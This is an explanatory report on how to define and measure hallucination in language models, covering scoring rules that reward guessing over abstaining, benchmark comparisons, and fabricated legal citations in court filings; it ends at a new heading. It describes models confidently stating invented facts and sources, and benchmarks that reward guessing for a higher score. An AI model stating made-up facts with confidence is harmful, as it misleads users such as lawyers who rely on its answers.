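# How to evaluate hallucination in language models: when errors occur, why, how far developers can prevent them, and whether users can steer them

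## What a hallucination is, and four questions to ask about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, write code and draft legal papers. Some of what they write is false but reads just as fluently and confidently as what is true. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the letters had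 come up.

### How a model comes to answer a question

In the first stage of building a model, called pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. Tokens can be whole words or pieces of words. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it.

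This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. After the words "was born on", any date in the right format is a likely continuation, and if the person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model has no information that would make the correct date more likely than the others. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that pretraining would lead to some falsehoods of this sort even if the training text contained no errors.

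After pretraining, a model does little besides continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good dialogue and reward responses that people rate highly, until it answers questions helpfully. This later training removes many falsehoods, but it can also preserve the model's tendency to guess if developers choose between versions using tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

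When a model answers a question, it may have supplied text to use as well as its training. The user may paste in a contract, or the product may run a web search and put the results in the prompt ahead of the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Supplied text usually helps, but it also makes hallucination harder to define, because the evaluator now has a second thing to check the answer against.

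### One word, several meanings

Two groups of researchers can disagree about whether the same reply is a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the text supplied to a model says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. The user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who study summaries would call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while those who test general knowledge would accept it because it is true.

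Liu and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source did not support, true or not. Once models began to answer questions without a source, it came to mean factual error in general. The older sense is still in use. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 evaluations in which people judged hallucinations, published between 2019 and 2024. Most of the judges compared the output with the source text, and only seven papers had them compare it with outside knowledge. In 11 papers the basis of comparison was unclear, and five gave no definition. Nearly half of the evaluations concerned summarisation, which partly explains why comparison with the source was so common. Even so, two published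 hallucination rates may easily measure different things.

Evaluators can disagree about how to classify an error even when the source is very short. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Van Deemter (2024) compares several descriptions that a program might write from a data record for a cheap Italian restaurant. "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the record. "A veggie restaurant" omits the price and the cuisine, and adds a detail the record neither supports nor rules out. One published scheme puts both descriptions in the same class because each adds and omits information. Another classifies the first as an intrinsic hallucination (the output contradicts the source) and the second as an extrinsic one (the source cannot settle the matter), but has no category for omissions. Van Deemter proposes asking whether the output follows logically from the input and the input from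 the output. This works well when the task is to put a record into words. For an open question, he concedes, there is no obvious input to compare with, so the evaluator has to ask what is objectively true.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the user's input, and separates it from factuality, which is correctness about the world. By these definitions, a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text has failed at factuality but has not hallucinated, though it still misinforms the reader. *HalluLens* therefore classes TruthfulQA, a widely used hallucination test, as primarily a test of factuality. The distinction matters in practice because training a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas supplying documents adds knowledge. But applying it requires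 the evaluator to know what the training data contained, and Bang and colleagues have to assume that it included Wikipedia.

The same dispute arose in December 2024, when the summary at the top of Google's search results presented a sequel to Disney's *Encanto* as real, with a release date, based on a page of fan fiction. In *36 posts tagged “hallucinations”*, a collection from his weblog, the programmer Willison called this a hallucination. Some readers objected that the model had done what it was supposed to do, which was to summarise the page it was given. Willison agreed that this wasn't a classic case, but applied the term to Google's system as a whole because it was making untrue statements about the world. Mike Caulfield, whom Willison quotes, would reserve the word for things made up out of nothing, and finds it nearly useless now that people apply it to any error.

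Some statements mislead without being false. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a computer-written basketball report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but he played for the other team. Reiter would count as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue. This rule makes sense for readers but is hard to apply, because judges must work out what a reader would infer, and van Deemter expects them to disagree substantially. Reiter also describes less serious difficulties. People disputed a sentence about a team's "frontcourt" because some take the word to cover two players and others three. They could also disagree about whether an attraction 10 km away is "close". A medical summary may report no family history of bowel issues and also a father with colon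 cancer, in which case one statement must be wrong, but nobody can tell which. Judges must also decide how to treat inferences that are likely but not certain.

Invented content is not a hallucination when the user asked for invention. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a test of nearly 11,000 prompts, rightly excludes creative and subjective tasks, since a short story is supposed to contain things that never happened. It does include a request to describe the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lifetimes did not overlap. A user who asks this wants history, so an account of the meeting counts as a hallucination.

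Liu and colleagues propose that anyone reporting a hallucination should state which body of facts served as the reference, what part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference, and a claim that the reference cannot settle counts as unknown. The reply about Holmes is therefore a hallucination if the reference is the passage, but not if it is the real world. This part of the proposal seems right, and it also settles the *Encanto* case. However, Liu and colleagues also reserve the word for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model has learnt to produce confident answers despite uncertainty. Because this makes the cause part of the definition, an evaluator would have to find out why ChatGPT expanded PGGB as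 it did before counting the answer, even though the cause is one of the things an evaluation should discover.

From here on, a hallucination means a plausible falsehood stated as fact or, where the model had a source text to work from, a claim that the text does not support. These are two different measurements, so every figure needs a note of which one it reports. The definition includes misconceptions repeated from the training data but excludes stories written on request. It also excludes the sentence about Isaiah Thomas if that sentence is judged only by its literal truth. Reiter's objection shows that this is a real weakness, but different judges would find it harder to apply a broader definition in the same way.

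### Three outcomes, and the weather forecaster

When asked a factual question with one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means that it gives no specific answer and, for example, says it does not know or asks for clarification. Many tests count wrong answers and abstentions together as "not correct", which hides how often the model answered wrongly. Bang and colleagues put short questions drawn from Wikipedia to 13 models, most of them from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 52.6% of the questions correctly and 43.3% wrongly, and abstained on 4.1%. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 31.6% correctly and 11.6% wrongly, and abstained on 56.8%. (The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.) GPT-4o gave far more correct answers than Llama 3.1, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones.

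Real answers often don't fit this scheme neatly. A biography contains dozens of claims, so Ravichander and colleagues break a long response into single facts and check each one. A hedged answer ("I would guess 1912") fits none of the three outcomes well, and Kalai and colleagues admit that they use the scheme as a deliberate simplification.

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of how likely its answer is to be right. The relevant property is calibration, which is how closely the confidence that a model states, or that researchers compute from its probabilities, matches how often its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for her 10% and 90% forecasts.

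A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, she could announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A calibrated model may also answer when it is unsure. If its best guess has a 20% chance of being right and it gives the guess without that probability, the user gets a false answer four times out of five. Liu and colleagues point out that abstention has limits too. If a program that navigates web pages fails to detect the "Submit" button, it can correctly report that it is unsure how to go on, but the form still isn't sent.

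### The four questions, and an invented citation

An evaluator can ask four questions about a model's hallucinations. Under what conditions do the errors occur? What causes them? How far can developers prevent them, and with what trade-offs? And can users change the model's behaviour by what they ask? No single author has proposed these questions as a set. This report builds the case for them from several works with different purposes, among them Burnell and colleagues' critique of aggregate scores, Ravichander and colleagues' finding that hallucination in one domain is a poor guide to hallucination in another, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal that a test's instructions to the model should state the penalty for a wrong answer. Any of these authors might accept one part of the argument and reject the rest.

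A legal memo shows why one answer does not suit everybody. A lawyer asks a model for a memo on whether a court should exclude a piece of evidence, and the memo cites a nonexistent decision with a convincing name, court and year. This happens often. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court documents containing AI hallucinations, and it held 1,600 examples from 35 countries according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He explains there that legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template, and that because no lawyer knows every past case, the only way to find out whether a case is real is to look it up.

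The lawyer is putting her name on a single memo. A US federal appeals court that fined two attorneys $15,000 each has warned that even one fake case can bring sanctions, Straight Arrow News reported in *Is it real or is it AI?*. She needs to know when invented citations are likely, such as on narrow points of law or when she asks for authority on a proposition that no court has ever upheld. She also needs to know whether telling the model to cite only real cases would help. Such an instruction may not be enough. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, reports that a model asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer told the chatbot to correct them and filed the result unread,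 and the judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. Whether or not instructions help, the lawyer with the memo has to check each citation herself.

The developer needs to know what caused the error, because different causes need different repairs. The model may have made up the citation without a source, or it may have had the right decision in its search results and garbled the name. Better search could help with the first error, but the second needs a different repair. The developer must also distinguish invented cases from real ones that are misused. *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes disciplinary charges in which the State Bar of California accuses one attorney of citing a case that did not exist and two that were irrelevant to his argument. A program that looks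 up every citation in an index would catch only the nonexistent case.

Preventing hallucinations can also make a model less useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company summary with the same title as the preprint, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is true, but a model that abstained from everything would avoid hallucinating without ever finding the lawyer a case. The developer therefore has to count both the bad citations that a cautious model avoids and the good ones it withholds.

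The buyer, a law firm choosing a research product, cannot repair the product and must judge it from outside. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites work by Magesh and colleagues which found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. The firm cannot tell from that range alone how its own kind of question would fare, how often a product declines to answer, or whether its lawyers could make the product more cautious for a court filing than for a first look at a problem. The firm also needs to know how serious the errors are. Reiter observes that a system with more hallucinations overall can be better if fewer of them do damage, and a firm would surely accept several wrong page numbers to avoid one invented case.

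## What a single score hides

Anyone who sums up a model's answers in one number gives relative weights to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Those weights can decide which model looks better. A law firm that would accept several wrong page numbers to avoid one invented case is similarly weighting two kinds of error.

Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The questions come without a source text, so a hallucination is a false statement about the world. The rubric was closed, meaning the prompt included no scoring rules for wrong answers or abstentions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%.

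### Seven measures of the same answers

Let C, W and A be the numbers of questions a model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, and let N be the total number of questions. Evaluators combine these counts in several ways. The values below are calculated from the published shares.

| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | 16.0% | 20.6% |
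| Error rate | W / N | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Coverage | (C + W) / N | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Risk | W / (C + W) | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" | W / (W + A) | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| Net score | 100 × (C − W) / N | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with error penalty L = 3 | 100 × (C − 3W) / N | −46.4 | −209.8 |

Risk is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, not counting abstentions. The "hallucination rate" in the benchmark AA-Omniscience is the share of questions the model answered wrongly rather than abstaining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The last two rows use the same scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. The score per 100 questions is then 100 × (C − L × W) / N. With L = 0 this is accuracy, and with L = 1 it is the net score.

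GPT-5-mini does better than o4-mini on every measure except accuracy and coverage, which measures only how often a model answers. For every 100 questions, o4-mini gives 4.6 more right answers than GPT-5-mini and 56 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra errors for each extra right answer. It therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 4.6/56, or about 0.08, of the credit for a right one. That would suit a pub quiz, but probably not legal or medical work. Even so, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have had a higher net score.

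OpenAI had published different figures for what seems to be the same pair of models. The company summary *Why language models hallucinate* gives "gpt-5-thinking-mini" 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% abstained, and o4-mini 24%, 75% and 1%. With more than 4,000 questions, chance would move an accuracy of 22% by little more than one percentage point, so it cannot explain a fall to 16%. The setup probably differed. Kalai and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, left its default settings unchanged, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. The summary does not give these details for its own run. The two runs may have allowed the model different amounts of reasoning, or used different instructions or graders, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

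The two models rank in the same order on every measure in both runs. But between the earlier run and the later one, GPT-5-mini's risk rose from 54% to 57% while its AA-style hallucination rate fell from 33% to 25%. It answered fewer questions and got a slightly larger share of those it answered wrong, so it appears less reliable on the first measure and more reliable on the second.

### When it pays to answer

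Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If it answers, it gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p. Its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

An abstention earns 0 for certain. Answering is therefore better only if p(1 + L) − L is above 0, which is the same as

p > L / (1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the correctness threshold, t, which is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. At L = 3, for example, a model that answers four questions, each with a 75% chance of being right, can expect to gain three points and lose three, so on average it does no better than abstaining.

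An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L again, and neither step changes how the models rank. The preprint *Why language models hallucinate* lists India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT among the human exams that have deducted marks for wrong answers.

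Plain accuracy is the case where L = 0. The threshold is then also 0, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so on average it scores higher than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this for any test on which a response scores either 1 or 0 and every abstention scores 0. The result holds even if the model has no estimate of its chances. As long as some response is correct and the list of plausible responses is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero of being correct. Giving that response therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

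Test designers can avoid this result by making "I don't know" the correct answer to some questions. For example, one such question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of an explosion and asks who probably planted the bomb. The proof also concerns only the best strategy for maximizing a score. It does not show that a given model will adopt that strategy, and GPT-5-mini had not, since it declined 63% of the questions. Declining so often put it behind o4-mini on accuracy, but it moved ahead once Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty.

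### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues also checked how common this kind of scoring is in ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), which they took from four leaderboards consulted in June 2025. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. Those nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's repair to a program passes a set of tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from experts.

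The exception is WildBench, where a model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some problems, such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore get a lower grade than a partly invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to explain why this cannot replace a count of hallucinations. A model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, has a calibration error of zero. A model that answers every question correctly, but also with 0% confidence, has the highest possible calibration error even though it gives no false answers.

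Kalai and colleagues reviewed tests that get attention rather than a random sample of all tests. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of evaluations, and some of them accept "I don't know". Abstention also isn't a sensible option on all ten tests in the review. IFEval, for example, gives instructions such as writing a summary of more than 300 words without commas, where a model can hardly be unsure of the facts. The count is still striking for the tests of knowledge among the ten, but a list of scoring rules cannot show whether such scoring has made models guess more.

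### Three measures, three leaders

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models, has built a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without search tools. They are told that saying they do not know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

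The main result was the net score, called the Omniscience Index. A model that grades the answers may also mark one as partly correct, such as "25" when the right figure is 24.8. Such an answer earns no points but counts as a question not answered correctly, so the full formula for the hallucination rate is W / (P + W + A), where P is the number of partly correct answers.

When the benchmark appeared, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues treat this as a limitation and suggest that a later version might deduct only half a point for an error. That would lower the confidence threshold for answering from one half to one third. Models that guess would then rank above one that never answers, but only because their errors would be counted as less harmful.

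Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, has these leaders:

| Place | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max setting), 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh setting), 67% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Command A+, 14% |

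Each column has a different winner. The rounded figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. Fable therefore gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. It is the better choice for someone who thinks a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good, and Carbon is better for everyone else. Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate, is not among the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

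The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few. The rate can also rise when a model improves. For example, if a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 10 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If an improved version correctly answers 30 of the questions the model used to decline and makes the same 10 errors, the rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. The rate does measure a model's tendency to answer rather than decline when it lacks the correct answer, which neither accuracy nor the net score isolates.

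The term "hallucination rate" is also easy to misread. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, published in April 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 86% of the 43% it did not get right, but a reader could easily conclude that 86% of its answers were false. The Decoder judged that the model looked more like a step backward at admitting uncertainty, although its article also reports a 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 on the benchmark and a modest improvement in hallucination.

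The comparison with rival models supports the criticism better. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard at that time, GPT-5.5 was third on net score with 20 points, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. Its accuracy was roughly two points higher than the Gemini model's, but it gave about 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions.

Even writers on AI can get the denominator of the hallucination rate wrong. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142%.

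### A different mix of questions

Changing the questions can also reverse an average, even if the formula stays the same. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on well-known facts | 2% | 8% |
| Error rate on obscure facts | 40% | 20% |
| Average if 10% of questions are obscure | 5.8% | 9.2% |
| Average if 50% of questions are obscure | 21% | 14% |

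The models are the same in the third and fourth rows. Model A has the lower average when fewer than about 23% of the questions concern obscure facts, and Model B does when the share is higher. A firm that mostly asks about narrow points of law would choose the wrong model if it relied on a test made up mostly of famous cases.

Something similar happened when Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark. For version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish the leading models, and most models' net scores fell. Artificial Analysis attributes the drop to the change in questions, not to any decline in the models. The top model also varies by field. In the original results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

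*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) makes the general case against such averages. Its best-known example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. The program misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its accuracy without improving the program. In another example, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at breast cancer screening, yet missed several cancers that all six had found.

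Burnell and colleagues also object that an average hides how much weight each task gets. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, gives a task about sports as much influence on the overall score as one about causal reasoning. They recommend that evaluators break results down by any feature of the questions that is known or suspected to affect performance, explain how they combined the parts, and publish the result for every question with a description of that question. Anyone could then recompute the average for a different purpose. But one analysis they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full.

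The article is about AI systems in general and does not discuss hallucination, but its argument applies with little change, as the table of invented error rates shows. Its recommendations have drawbacks, some of which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. Labeling the questions takes work, and small subsets of data can produce chance findings. Jackson and colleagues released 10% of their questions, which is 600, or about 14 per topic. An accuracy of 50% on 14 questions has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 26 percentage points, so Jackson and colleagues rightly warn against using the public set to compare models by field.

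They kept the other 90% of the questions private so that developers could not train models on them. That is a good reason, but keeping questions private conflicts with the recommendation to publish information about every question. An evaluator could still publish each question's outcome and topic without its wording.

### The case for one number

Burnell and colleagues grant that an average lets people compare systems at a glance. Artificial Analysis makes a stronger claim for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company accepts that the index may not apply directly to every use, but is confident that it is more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric.

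A single score has the advantage of making models comparable, provided the test, prompt and grader are the same for all of them. In some comparisons, the size of the penalty for wrong answers doesn't affect the ranking. If one model gives at least as many right answers as another and fewer wrong ones, it scores at least as high whatever the penalty. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39% when AA-Omniscience appeared, but Grok 4 answered about 39% of the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. A single score ranks such a pair correctly, but it is misleading when one model gives both more right answers and more wrong ones, as with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, or Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1.

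The argument that most people look only at the headline figure is harder to dismiss. The preprint quotes Stanford's 2025 AI Index report, which says that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". If most people do look only at that figure, an evaluator will influence developers more by including a penalty for errors in it than by adding a separate table. Kalai and colleagues draw the same conclusion and want to change how the main benchmarks are scored. This is a good argument for a better headline number, but it gives no reason to withhold the counts behind it.

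Artificial Analysis has moved some way in this direction. Its Intelligence Index gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Although the two parts enter separately, their weights still imply a threshold for guessing that varies from model to model. A model that gets half of the questions right and a quarter wrong would raise its index by answering one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 67%. For a model that gets a fifth right and a fifth wrong, the threshold is about 43%. Probably nobody chose these thresholds deliberately.

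A buyer choosing one product has to rank the candidates, and a single score is the right tool for that if the buyer accounts for how harmful an error would be in their own work and what mix of questions the work involves. Suppose that 70% of a firm's questions concern obscure points. With the hypothetical error rates above, the firm can expect Model A to be wrong on about 29% of its questions and Model B on about 16%. It could not have calculated this from either published average. It needs the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each type of question, which also let it calculate a score with whatever penalty for errors it chooses. That score would still treat all wrong answers alike, so a firm that cares more about invented cases than wrong page numbers would have to count the two separately.

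## When errors occur: varying the conditions

To find out when a model makes errors, an evaluator chooses features of the question or its setting that might affect errors, called factors, and changes one while keeping the others the same. Web search is easy to test because the same model can answer the same questions with search on and with search off. Subject field is harder to test because legal and medical questions also tend to differ in length, format and obscurity. Unless the evaluator matches the questions on those features, a difference in error rates may be due to them rather than to the field.

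Each condition then needs an error rate and a confidence interval. A model that gets 5 of 100 questions wrong has an error rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Differences between conditions need intervals too. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 17 models hallucinated 21 percentage points more often under one framing of a coding request than under two others, with an interval of 8 to 34 points.

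Running each condition once may also mislead. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments, and several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. It also cites a re-evaluation in which single-run leaderboards ranked at least one pair of models in the opposite order from the majority result of three runs in 83% of cases.

The last step is to test whether the error rates measured under each condition predict errors on new questions. Suppose a model gets 5% of common questions and 35% of obscure ones wrong, and the two kinds are equally frequent. A forecast based only on the average would give every question a 20% chance of error. If an error counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, the squared difference between forecast and outcome averages 0.16. Forecasting 5% for common questions and 35% for obscure ones lowers that average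 to about 0.14. If separating questions by a factor doesn't lower the average on new questions, the factor is not worth reporting.

### Four fields, with and without search

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Each conversation has three turns, with a second language model playing the user and asking two follow-up questions. The models being tested must cite a source for every factual claim. In the first three fields, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations per model, took up to five claims from each answer, and used a program to look up the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs where needed. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source does not exist as cited or does not fully support the claim. In programming, a whole response counts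 as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

These rates therefore count unsupported claims, including true statements with the wrong citation. The table gives percentages for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
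| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. In law, though, it helped only Claude, and in programming it helped only GPT-5.2. The rates for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming rose slightly, but within the range of chance. A firm that bought GPT-5.2 with search because the average improved would have seen no measurable benefit on these legal questions.

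Search was better at preventing invented sources than invented content. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share not supported by the source fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Claude, these shares fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. A lawyer who checks only that a cited case exists would miss most errors about what the source says.

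The differences between fields are harder to interpret. Without search, both models made unsupported claims about twice as often on medical questions as on legal ones, but the two sets contain different kinds of question. The legal set mixes bar-exam scenarios with other legal questions, while the medical set consists of essay questions on published guidelines. Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with short questions in five fields, where the field seemed to make no difference. The gap between law and medicine may therefore come from the form of the questions or the kind of source they require, rather than from the field itself. Evaluators should still report fields separately, because Ravichander and colleagues found that results in no single domain predict results in the others.

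### Obscure facts and invented ones

Researchers have long suspected that models make more mistakes about subjects few people write about. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues published PopQA, a set of questions that can test this, and linked errors to the subject's popularity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and tests LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered about 5% of questions correctly on the least popular subjects and 52% on the most popular.

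The overall error rate fell from 95% to 48% as the subject's popularity rose, so the paper's figures support a link between the two. The paper nevertheless disputes the link, because wrong answers that draw on something the model has learnt about the subject rose from 1% to 14%. That increase is a good reason not to trust an answer merely because its subject is famous.

The link nearly disappears in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), where models had to match clinical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often models invented a code for it was −0.04, so frequency accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The paper measured frequency by counting concepts in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The result is little evidence about frequency in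 training data, because a diagnosis can be common in hospital notes while its numerical code rarely appears in anything a model was trained on. It does mean that a hospital can't restrict its checks to rare diagnoses.

A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain models' wrong answers either. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, and scored each scientist's fame from the length, views and external links of their page. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous, whereas a preference for famous names would have led to more.

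Models also hallucinate more about some kinds of fact than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about 3,000 made-up subjects and compared hallucination rates across types of relation, such as a person's profession or birthplace. For each relation, the paper measured how closely a single linear formula, applied to a model's internal numbers for a subject, produces the answer. Models hallucinated more on relations that fit such a formula better, with a correlation of about 0.68 after controlling for name and prompt length. Differences in the subjects' fame cannot explain this, since none of them existed.

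In their smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates to ask about little-known artworks, papers with fewer than 50 citations, and invented artworks and papers. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. Each category had only 50 questions, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Still, testing a model's caution only with invented names will probably make it look safer than it is.

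Hallucination rates also varied by programming language. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of responses about Python, which is very widely used, against 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. In Fan and colleagues' table, every model did best in Python except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which did slightly better in R (29.3% against 30.0%), although their text states that Python was best for every model.

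### Questions with no answer

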